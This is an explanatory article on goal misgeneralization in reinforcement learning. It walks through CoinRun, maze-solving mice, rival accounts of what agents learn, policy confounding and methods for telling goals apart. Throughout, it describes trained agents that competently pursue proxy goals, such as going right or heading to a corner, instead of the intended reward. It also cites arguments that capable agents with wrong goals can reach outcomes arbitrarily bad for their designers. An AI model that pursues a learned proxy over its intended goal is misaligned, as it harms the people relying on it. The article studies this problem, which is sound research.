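# Test environments that separate location, direction and object goals in reinforcement-learning agents

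## Why several goals can explain the same trained behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated maze. At each time step it receives an observation, often just the picture on the screen, and picks an action. Some outcomes bring a reward, a number that the designers assign to things they want to happen. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

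The rule that takes in an observation and puts out an action is the agent's policy. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and training consists of changing the numbers inside it. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the training algorithm tries to raise the return, which adds up the rewards of an episode and shrinks the later ones a little:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 10 at step 200 counts for 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.2.

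Designers specify an agent's reward, but they don't directly specify the goal it learns. An observer has to infer that goal from the agent's behaviour, and behaviour in training often fits several goals equally well. If the reward has been in the same place in every training episode, an agent that reliably gets there may have learned to go to that place, to keep moving in one direction, to reach a nearby landmark, or to seek the rewarded object itself.

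Many agents also have two parts, which complicates the question. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second output that estimates future discounted reward from the current observation. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely. Only the actor controls the agent's movement. Both parts learn from the same rewards, but they may come to rely on different cues. The critic could give its highest estimates to one thing while the actor moves the agent toward another.

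### CoinRun as trained

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple side-scrolling platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, moving enemies and chasms, all of which kill the character on contact. The episode ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward. Perfect play takes 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level.

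A level is one layout of the game, made up of the walls, the start, the objects and the agent's view of them. A program builds each CoinRun level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. This method is called procedural generation, and it is meant to stop agents from memorising levels.

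CoinRun agents generalise rather well to new levels if they train on enough of them. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained agents on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of those but just 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, and the critic of one such agent seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, using irrelevant background objects as cues. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99 per cent of new ones. They can't be replaying a stored list of moves, and have instead learned to jump, dodge and land in places they have never been.

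Platforms, crates, obstacles and enemies change from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) made CoinRun famous as a puzzle about goals. Its experiments adapted the later version of the game from Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced. In the training levels, the coin lies at the right end, next to a wall. Touching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. The standard training run used 100,000 levels and lasted 200 million time steps.

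The agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels that, by default, is centred on the agent and shows only part of the level, according to the documentation of the *Procgen Benchmark* software. The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current picture alone.

### Three goals with one score

Three agents could be equally good at jumping and dodging but have different goals. One could have an object goal, to get the coin. Another could have a direction goal, to go as far right as possible. The third could have a landmark goal, to reach the end wall.

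All three agents start at the far left. The coin and the wall are out of view for most of the level, so even the coin-seeker has to travel right to find anything, and it meets the same chasms and enemies as the other two. Near the end, the coin and the wall come into view. The coin-seeker runs to the coin. The other two keep going right and run into the coin because it lies in front of the wall. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives each agent a reward of 10. If the trip took 200 steps, each has a discounted return of about 8.2.

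The training algorithm uses only these numbers, so nothing pushes the second and third agents to become more like the first. Because the episode ends at the coin, those two agents also never reach the wall without a reward, an experience that might correct them.

It may seem odd that an agent could be rewarded thousands of times for touching a coin and still have learned something other than "coin". A toy example from Hilton and colleagues helps. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate of success ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 points for the coin and −1 for the wall, and the effect would be much the same. In general, any two weights will do that satisfy

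$$w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}} = 2.$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. A weight of 2 on the coin and 0 on the wall satisfies it, and so does a weight of 0 on the coin and 2 on the wall. More levels of the same kind don't narrow down the weights, because each one gives the same equation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that inductive bias and chance determine which solution an agent learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a given network and training method to favour some solutions over others. Chance enters through, for instance, the random values the network starts with. Their account allows for the wrong goal to emerge but doesn't predict when it will.

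They also use "goal" in a modest sense that is worth keeping. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing that task well. The network need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire for it. On this reading, a CoinRun agent's behaviour on its training levels is consistent with all three goals, and while it stays on those levels there is no hidden fact about which one it "really" has. Only levels where the three goals require different moves can answer that question.

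### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Going right is a proxy goal in CoinRun because it earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in one corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same route in almost every maze.

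Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent competently pursues the proxy under new conditions. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent gets low reward in the new environment, continues to act capably, and appears to be optimising some reward other than the intended one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their formal version doesn't specify how low the reward must be. The problem can arise even with a perfectly specified goal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates with CoinRun. The agent in that game receives reward if and only if it collects the coin, but the training levels don't contain enough information to identify the coin as the goal.

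Capability failure is different. There the agent simply stops coping, whatever its goal may have been.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

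The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they flipped the agent's picture upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they left the picture alone and replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner around every obstacle and from one penalty to the next, even though its observations included the rewards it was getting. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still navigate well but used that skill for the goal "follow the partner".

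Both changes lower the agent's score, so an experimenter has to look at where the agent went to tell which failure occurred. The scores can still differ in size, and here the competent failure scored lower. An agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bad partner ended far below zero.

Shah and colleagues add a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. The agent must be able to do the intended task in the new setting after a little extra tuning. Without this condition, an agent that could still run right but could no longer recognise coins, for example, would count as having the wrong goal, though one might prefer to say that it had lost a skill. The two cases are not always easy to distinguish, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of a capability provisional.

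### The same coin in four sets of coordinates

The goal "go where the reward was" is ambiguous because the same location can be correctly described in several ways at once. In a frame of CoinRun near the end of a level, for example, the agent might stand in the middle of the picture, at about pixel column 32, with the coin at column 52 in image coordinates. The same coin is also four squares ahead of the agent, in square 60 counting from the left edge of the level, and one square to the left of an object, the end wall. These numbers are made up and assume five pixels to a square.

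Each set of coordinates is a reference frame, and a goal that is fixed in one frame may move in the others. An agent could have learned to head for the right-hand side of the picture, to keep going forwards, to reach square 60, or to reach the spot beside the end wall. If the origin is at the coin, the goal is to reach the coin, which is an object goal.

Some of these frames are more closely correlated during training than others. The camera follows the agent, so as long as the agent faces right, the position four squares ahead is always at column 52 of the picture. Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins never appeared in the left half of their agent's observations. Level coordinates are only loosely correlated with the other frames, because levels differ in length. Square 60 is the end of one level and the middle of another, so an agent that stopped there would often miss the coin. Ordinary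 CoinRun training therefore already counts against the goal of reaching a fixed square. Training in a maze of constant size with the cheese always in the same corner would not count against such a goal. Which goals remain possible after training depends on what the designers happened to vary, and one has to check this separately for each environment.

### What depends on the answer

As long as the coin stays by the wall, an agent that seeks coins and one that goes right behave in practically the same way. If the coin is halfway along the level instead, the coin-seeking agent should stop there, while the other should run past it or touch it only by accident. The section on relocating the reward covers what trained agents actually do.

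The reason an agent fails also affects how to repair it. If it can't handle a new kind of chasm, more practice at jumping is a sensible remedy. If it is heading for the wrong thing, that practice may do nothing or make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are rewarding. A better model of the world would normally reduce the agent's mistakes, but if its model of what is rewarding is systematically biased, better planning only makes it more efficient at reaching the wrong outcomes.

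Langosco and colleagues give a related reason for treating the two failures separately. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the designers' standards. Good performance in training does not rule out a wrong goal, because the skill that produces a high score on 100,000 levels would also carry the agent past the coin.

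## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have offered six explanations of what agents learn when the reward is always in much the same place: a direction goal, a landmark goal, a location goal, an object goal, a route response, and a mixture in which no single goal applies in every situation. Each is a reasonable explanation for at least one agent.

### Going one way

A direction goal is a disposition to keep moving one way, such as right, as far as possible. Koch, Langosco and colleagues proposed this explanation for CoinRun in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of their 2022 paper. They suggested that the CoinRun agent and an agent trained in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top-right corner had both learned "action space" proxies.

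Under this explanation, a goal can be simple in terms of the agent's actions, even if it is not simple in terms of what the agent sees. To seek a coin, the network has to find the coin in the image and work out which direction it is in, whereas to go right it only has to make rightward actions more likely everywhere. The network has to detect saws and chasms whatever its goal.

This is quite persuasive for CoinRun, where a good run consists almost entirely of steps and jumps to the right, but less so for the maze. The path to the top-right corner of a maze often leads left or down for a while, and an agent that only favoured "up" and "right" would get stuck in the first dead end. Reaching the corner requires path-finding, which depends on what the agent sees. The 2022 version of the paper dropped the shared label and distinguished directional proxies, as in CoinRun, from location proxies,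 as in the maze.

Even for CoinRun, the 2021 version by Koch and colleagues describes the learned goal loosely, as "move right" in one place and as reaching the end of the level in another. A footnote in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post on which goals agents pick up by default, distinguishes these goals. They might lead to different behaviour if the agent didn't start at the left edge or the level didn't end at the right edge.

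### Reaching a place

"Location proxy" can also mean two things. An agent with a location goal is disposed to reach fixed coordinates, whatever is there. An agent with a landmark goal is disposed to reach a place defined by the surrounding structure, such as an end wall or the top-right corner. Training in mazes of different sizes is evidence against a location goal, as is training on CoinRun levels of different lengths.

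TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes an agent trained in mazes ranging from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, with the cheese placed at random within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Smaller mazes were surrounded by extra wall. A 3 by 3 maze had 11 squares of it on each side, so it occupied columns 12 to 14 and its top-right corner was at (14, 14). In the largest mazes the corner was at (25, 25), which is solid wall in the smallest ones. No fixed square could have been the goal in all these mazes, so if this agent has learned to reach a place, its goal is a landmark goal.

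The case for a true location goal is better in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. There the agent always observes a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and the corner that usually holds the cheese is always the same cell, so going to the corner always means going to that cell. The network can also represent the cell easily, because its convolutional layers feed into a dense layer that can give each part of the grid its own weights.

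In CoinRun, the obvious landmark is the end wall. Hilton and colleagues found 16 patterns that the network in *Understanding RL Vision* had learned to detect, one of which was a long wall facing left. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic of their CoinRun agent had learned "move to the wall" as its proxy, since its value estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. The actor seems to have learned something else, because it kept running straight through the end wall when the researchers made it permeable. The same agent can therefore provide evidence for a landmark goal in its critic and a direction goal in its actor.

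An agent can also reach a landmark without representing it as a destination. A reader replying to TurnTrout guessed that some filters in the maze network push the mouse away from the bottom-left corner and others pull it towards the top-right one. Both kinds might just respond to the edge where the maze's texture meets that of the surrounding wall.

### Seeking the object

An object goal is a disposition to reach a thing that the agent recognises by its features, wherever it is. Designers usually intended this goal, and the famous examples of agents learning a different one are not enough reason to dismiss it as an explanation.

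The main argument for the object-goal explanation is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. A filter that has learned to detect coins on the right will therefore also detect them on the left, even if no coin appeared there during training. An object goal can use the filter's output directly, but a goal that depends on position also requires a later part of the network to combine what the filter detected with where it detected it.

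*Understanding RL Vision* also provides evidence that a CoinRun network can detect coins. One of the patterns it identified was the coin itself, whose presence raised the critic's estimate of success. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step because of a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had apparently mistaken for a coin. However, that shape was next to a wall, where coins always were in training. The critic's estimate also doesn't show whether the actor would make the agent turn round for a coin behind it.

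An object goal could also be any of several goals, depending on which features the agent might use to identify the target. An agent trained on a red cross could seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in small mazes and then offered them pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never encountered. The researchers fitted one score per object for each agent. In about 90 per cent of untested pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Some features influenced the agents' choices much more than others.

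### Repeating a route

A route response is a tendency to repeat a learned sequence of moves or turns from the start. Koch and colleagues expect it when the training levels are too similar, because the agent then memorises a series of actions that works in training but fails elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues classify this as a capability failure, and used a simulated 20 by 20 grid to show how it differs from a location goal. In one set of simulated paths, the agent goes to the old goal square even after the goal has moved. In the other, the agent knows only the route from its usual start, so it moves at random until it reaches that route and then follows it. They then calculated the probability that each set came from an agent pursuing some square rather than a simple device reacting to whatever cell lies in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for the paths to the old goal and about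 0.07 for the route-followers.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, make the best case that varied levels don't rule out route responses. They argue that an agent can narrow its own experience. Once its policy settles down, it keeps taking the same paths, and facts that hold only on those paths start to look like facts about the world. They call this policy confounding.

Their main example is a T-shaped maze. At the start the agent sees a green or a purple signal, and it must then go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal pays +1 and the wrong one −1, and each step costs 0.1. At first the agent has to remember the signal. But once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position already reveals which signal it saw, and the network can drop the signal without losing any reward. In the notation of causal inference,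 where "do" marks something an experimenter brings about,

$$R(\text{at green goal}) = +1, \qquad R(\text{do}(\text{at green goal})) = \pm 1.$$

An agent that follows its habit reaches the green goal only after a green signal, but if an experimenter puts the agent there, it might have seen a signal of either colour.

To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, which was also used for the CoinRun and maze agents and learns only from the current policy's attempts. These agents improved on the icy version early in training, but their scores there fell once they had settled on their preferred paths. Agents trained with DQN, which also reuses stored experience from older policies, kept doing well when the store held 100,000 experiences but got worse when it held 10,000.

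These agents choose each action based on where they are, rather than replaying a list of moves, but the action makes sense only if the agent got there in the usual way. In another test, a corridor has a key at the beginning and a door at the end. If the researchers place an agent near the door without the key, its actions don't make sense, because in training it always had the key by that point.

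The environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic ones. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, cites five earlier studies that found policy confounding. In some of them, the agents used timers, their own posture or their previous actions to track how far through an episode they were. Replacing 20 per cent of the agents' actions with random ones stopped PPO agents in the T-maze from getting worse on the icy version, but random noise was not enough in the corridor with the key.

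### No single goal

The explanations so far each assume one rule for all situations. Shard theory instead holds that a trained network contains several influences on its choices, called shards, and that the context determines which of them are active. TurnTrout and a team of researchers studied the cheese-maze network with this theory in mind. Before publishing any results, TurnTrout asked readers to estimate the chance that the network had a single objective, several goals for different contexts, or something weirder. Four informed readers disagreed widely, putting the chance of a single objective at 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 per cent.

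Training might favour a mixture here because the mouse has to cross a maze of up to 25 squares and then find the cheese within a small block. "Head for the top right" gets it through the long part of the trip, and "go to the cheese if it is near" gets it through the end. Several of the readers predicted this combination, and one guessed that the cheese would stop having any effect beyond about five squares.

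The network's structure supports the same conclusion. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, so linking the mouse to nearby cheese takes fewer layers than tracing a path across the whole maze. However, these mazes have exactly one path between any two squares, and two long branches might both end in the top-right block. The mouse would then need to know at the fork, far from the cheese, which branch to take, and training would reward long-range cheese-seeking. How often such mazes occur in training would have to be measured.

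*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* states the idea as a "locality hypothesis", in which the agent heads for the corner by default and responds to the cheese only at close range. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives some evidence for context-dependence, reporting that features of a maze help to predict whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner. But in a blog post with the same title, the team rejects describing the agent's goals as some combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right region".

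A mixture is also the hardest explanation to refute. The claim that an agent sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese fits almost any result. To be testable, the explanation has to specify in advance when each influence takes over, for example that the agent goes to the corner unless the cheese is within five squares.

### Which proxies are easier to learn

Koch and colleagues say an agent should be more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is simpler than the true goal, if it gives frequent feedback while the true reward is rare, or if the network can predict the proxy easily but can't predict the true reward without it. The last condition doesn't fit CoinRun very well, because the coin is a small yellow disc that looks the same in every level, and the network evidently can detect it.

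The CoinRun agent gets no reward for moving right, so the frequent-feedback explanation has to work through discounting. If the coin is 200 steps away, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.008. This loss is tiny, but it applies at each of the 200 steps, so training keeps pushing the agent slightly to the right throughout the level. Because the coin is in view only near the end, the agent gets far more practice at moving right than at approaching a coin.

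*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* develops the argument from simplicity. Suppose a network has three parameters. The possible networks form a surface if a goal fixes one parameter, and a line if it fixes two. Training that wanders through this space is more likely to reach the surface than the line. If simpler goals fix fewer parameters, training should find them more often.

For CoinRun, though, the post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second is bound to be more complex because it contains the first. The comparison should be with "go to the coin", and it isn't obvious that a network needs more parameters for that than for finding the end of a level.

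In a reply to the post, a reader suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than their final complexity. The post has an example of this from a small world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. The agent first chops every tree it can and only later learns to hold back when six or fewer remain. Training corrects the early habit because overcutting reduces reward. In CoinRun, an early habit of going right can persist because it doesn't reduce reward.

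An early habit may even prevent a later one from forming. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another that shared a feature with it, the agents came to value the shared feature more, and valued the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. If moving right already predicts the reward in CoinRun, an agent may likewise learn little about the coin. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments compared colours and shapes, not objects and directions.

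The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied how easy a proxy was to see. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, so "go to the dish" was a proxy for "go to the cheese". The mouse observed each maze as a stack of grids, or channels, that marked where things were. One channel marked the cheese, and the researchers varied how many identical channels marked the dish. The two goals were otherwise symmetrical. With one dish channel, agents mostly learned to seek the cheese, even when very few training mazes separated the cheese from the dish. Extra dish channels made agents from standard training much more likely to go for the dish. The dish gave no reward in any version, so its prominence alone was enough to change which goal these agents tended to learn.

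Their main experiments also suggest that a location is harder to train away as a proxy than an object. Under standard training, the mouse stopped following the dish once the cheese and dish were apart in about 1 per cent of mazes, even though the dish had six channels at the time. It stopped following the corner only once the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes.

These arguments can't predict what a particular agent has learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that repeating the same training with a different random seed could change which objects the agents preferred. Researchers can use arguments about ease to decide which rival explanations to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

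### A constructed example

This invented example shows how much a test has to change before all the explanations make different predictions. Training takes place in an open 9-by-9 grid surrounded by solid walls. Cells have coordinates (column, row), counted from the bottom left. The agent always starts at (1, 1) and the object is always at (9, 9), so the shortest route takes 8 moves right and 8 moves up.

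Five competent agents have learned this task perfectly:

- The location agent goes to cell (9, 9).
- The landmark agent goes to the top-right corner, where the right-hand wall meets the top wall.
- The direction agent goes right as far as it can, then up as far as it can.
- The object agent goes to the object.
- The route agent makes 8 moves right, then 8 moves up, and stops.

To keep the paths simple, the location and landmark agents also make their rightward moves first. Touching the object ends the episode. Otherwise, only the agent's final cell counts.

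| Test | Location | Landmark | Direction | Object | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Object moved to (3, 7) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (3, 7) | (9, 9) |
| Start moved to (5, 2) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Both moved | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (3, 7) | (9, 9) |
| Both moved, 13 by 13 grid, solid walls | (9, 9) | (13, 13) | (13, 13) | (3, 7) | (13, 10) |
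| Both moved, 13 rows, permeable wall at column 13, free cells to column 16 | (9, 9) | (13, 13) | (16, 13) | (3, 7) | (13, 10) |

Moving the object distinguishes the object agent from all the others, but it doesn't distinguish the others from one another. If an agent ignored the object and went to (9, 9), an experimenter could conclude little more than that it had no simple object goal.

Moving the start to test for a route response does not separate the explanations here, because the walls of the small grid bring every agent to (9, 9), whatever it has learned. From (5, 2), the route agent reaches the right-hand wall after 4 moves, and its other 4 moves to the right have no effect. It then reaches the top after 7 moves up, and the eighth has no effect.

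In a larger grid the walls no longer do this. As long as nothing blocks it, the route agent ends at

$$\text{start} + (8, 8),$$

which is (13, 10) from the new start. The location agent still stops at (9, 9), while the corner has moved to (13, 13). Only the landmark and direction agents still end in the same cell, because the solid wall that marks the corner also stops anything moving right.

In the last test, a visible wall runs along the right-hand side of column 13, but agents can walk through it. Three more columns lie beyond it, and agents can't go past column 16, although nothing there looks like a wall. The landmark agent stays in the visible corner at (13, 13). The direction agent walks through the wall and ends at (16, 13), so all five agents now end in different cells.

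An agent with a mixture of these goals could still look like it has only one. Suppose an agent goes to the object when the object is within some distance and otherwise heads for the corner. At the start, the straight-line distance to the object is $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.4$ cells, and moving right increases it. With a limit of 5 cells, the agent ends at (13, 13) and looks like a pure landmark agent, while with a limit of 6 it ends at (3, 7) and looks like a pure object agent. To detect the mixture, an experimenter would have to test the agent with the object in many places.

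Reference frames cause a similar problem. If the picture always shows the whole grid, an agent whose goal is "go to the top right of the picture" also ends up at (16, 13), so it looks as if it has a direction goal.

The last test also does not separate the corner from the first wall met. An agent could have learned to go right until it meets a wall, then up until it meets a wall, and stop there. It would earn full reward in training, and its predicted behaviour matches the landmark agent's in every row of the table. Adding a short piece of wall on the right-hand side of cell (7, 2) would tell the two apart. The landmark agent would walk round it and finish at (13, 13), while the other agent would turn upwards there and finish at (7, 13). An agent that heads for the longest wall before turning upwards would still finish at (13, 13), and ruling that out would take another level.

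## When a test level can tell two goals apart

A test level helps to choose between two goals only if agents pursuing them can behave differently there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this precise by comparing sets of policies. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ if $R$ is the goal. Let $\Pi^*(\theta)$ be the set of policies with the highest possible expected return for the true goal, and $\tilde\Pi^*(\theta)$ the corresponding set for the proxy goal. Each set usually contains many policies, because a maze may have several equally short routes and because an agent's moves no longer affect its return once there is no more reward to collect.

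A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\tilde\Pi^*(\theta) \subseteq \Pi^*(\theta),$$

which means that every policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the true goal perfectly. A mouse maze with the cheese in the usual corner is like this. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one perfect pursuer of the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a constant $C$:

$$\tilde\Pi^*(\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^R(\pi;\theta) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C\}.$$

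If the cheese is at the opposite end of the maze from the corner, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without ever eating, so the level is distinguishing for any reasonably small $C$.

When $C = 0$, every level belongs to one of the two classes. With a larger $C$, some levels can belong to neither. Suppose every policy that pursues the proxy perfectly still gets the cheese, but up to five steps late. With a discount factor of 0.999, the delay reduces the reward by up to about 0.5%, so the level is in neither class when $C = 0.05$.

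These definitions treat the true goal and the proxy differently. If the cheese lies halfway along the only path to the corner, and the episode continues after the mouse eats it, any mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner also gets the cheese as early as possible. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, even though a mouse that stops at the cheese does perfectly on the true goal and fails on the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ignore this mismatch deliberately, because they want to know whether training in a level discourages agents from pursuing the proxy. Training in this level can't do so, since the corner-seeking mouse gets full reward.

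An experimenter can learn more by watching the mouse than from its reward alone. If the mouse stops at the cheese, it isn't pursuing the corner, at least not competently, so even this non-distinguishing level could provide evidence against a corner goal. If it continues to the corner, it could have either goal, because a cheese-seeker has nothing left to do after reaching the cheese. The definitions are therefore a little too strict for testing. CoinRun doesn't provide this extra evidence, because the episode ends at the coin.

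A level is "possibly distinguishing", the second class, if some perfect corner-seekers miss the cheese, but the mouse under test may not be one of them. Suppose a mouse starts in an open room with the corner two cells to the right and two cells up, and the cheese is in the middle cell. Four of the six shortest routes to the corner go through the cheese, so a corner-seeker that picks one of the six at random gets it two times in three. Reaching the cheese in this room is therefore weak evidence of a cheese goal.

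### What experiments can and can't identify

Researchers studied how to infer goals from behaviour before anyone applied the problem to agents like these. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an expert, often a person, and tries to infer the reward function the expert is maximising. Many reward functions usually fit the expert's behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons for this.

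Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. If four states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns these into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but the best policy stays the same. In general, $R$ and $\alpha R + c$ are interchangeable for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. Amin and Singh also include a more awkward case, in which an agent gets the same reward everywhere, so whatever it does is optimal. This means no experiment can rule out that a mouse which always runs to the cheese is indifferent to it, although an indifferent mouse would be unlikely to do this fifty times in a row.

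Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that the observer has tried. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, but another square, y, might also give a smaller reward if the agent can pass through it without lengthening its route to x. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent chooses y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives some idea of how much more x is worth.

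Langosco and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization. The training levels leave the intended goal and the learned one experimentally unidentifiable, and the agent doesn't meet a situation that separates them until testing. Different levels can in principle solve this problem, though not representational unidentifiability. The latter hardly matters, because two goals that never lead to different behaviour are the same for practical purposes.

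An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to find the reward of every state. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the states are first paired up, and the agent chooses between the two states in each pair. Every round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, and a similar search finds the least rewarding one. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for $\alpha$ determines the rewards of all states in parallel. The number of environments grows as $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and precision $\epsilon$. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure needs about 21 environments.

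That result assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that the observer sees its whole policy, and that an action can send the agent from any state to any other. Someone who can only move walls and objects has far less control over where actions lead. The procedure also assumes that reward depends on a known list of states. If the agent's goal depends on the position of something in the image it sees, a list of maze squares won't include that goal.

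### Wrong goal or lost competence

Asking which goal an agent pursues only makes sense if the agent is behaving competently. Langosco and colleagues check this with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two descriptions of the same path. In one, the system is an agent that picks moves to reach some goal, and in the other, it is a device that reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, such as "turn right at a wall".

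Neither description commits itself to one goal or one rule. Each is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates. For a path $\tau$, the two mixtures are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $R$ runs over possible goals, $d$ runs over possible devices, and $\eta$ is the probability given to each before seeing the path. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

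$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues took every accessible square in their gridworld as a candidate goal, plus the square where the goal currently was. To calculate the probability of a path under each goal, they modelled an agent that makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another move otherwise, then averaged the path's probability over all $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore still count as an agent. The candidate devices' only input is the kind of cell ahead of them.

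The researchers wrote scripts to produce four types of path, each from a random start:

| Case | What the path does | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $p(\text{agent} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Shortest path to the goal in its fixed place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | Goal has moved, but the path leads to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost competence | Random moves, for up to 50 steps, until it meets one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
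| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean that a description fits better, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood. For the path to the old goal the difference is 15.9, which makes the agent description about 8 million times as likely as the device description. The random wandering fits both descriptions badly, but it fits the device description slightly better.

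The last column separates competent behaviour from incompetent behaviour, but it doesn't separate a wrong goal from the right one, since both score 0.9999. The formal version of Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires low reward as well as paths that the agent mixture fits better, on average, than the device mixture. To find out which goal the policy is pursuing, one can calculate the posterior, the probability of each goal after seeing the path:

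$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

If the goal has moved and the agent's path ends at the old square, the probability that the agent was heading for that square should rise well above the probability that it was heading for the new one.

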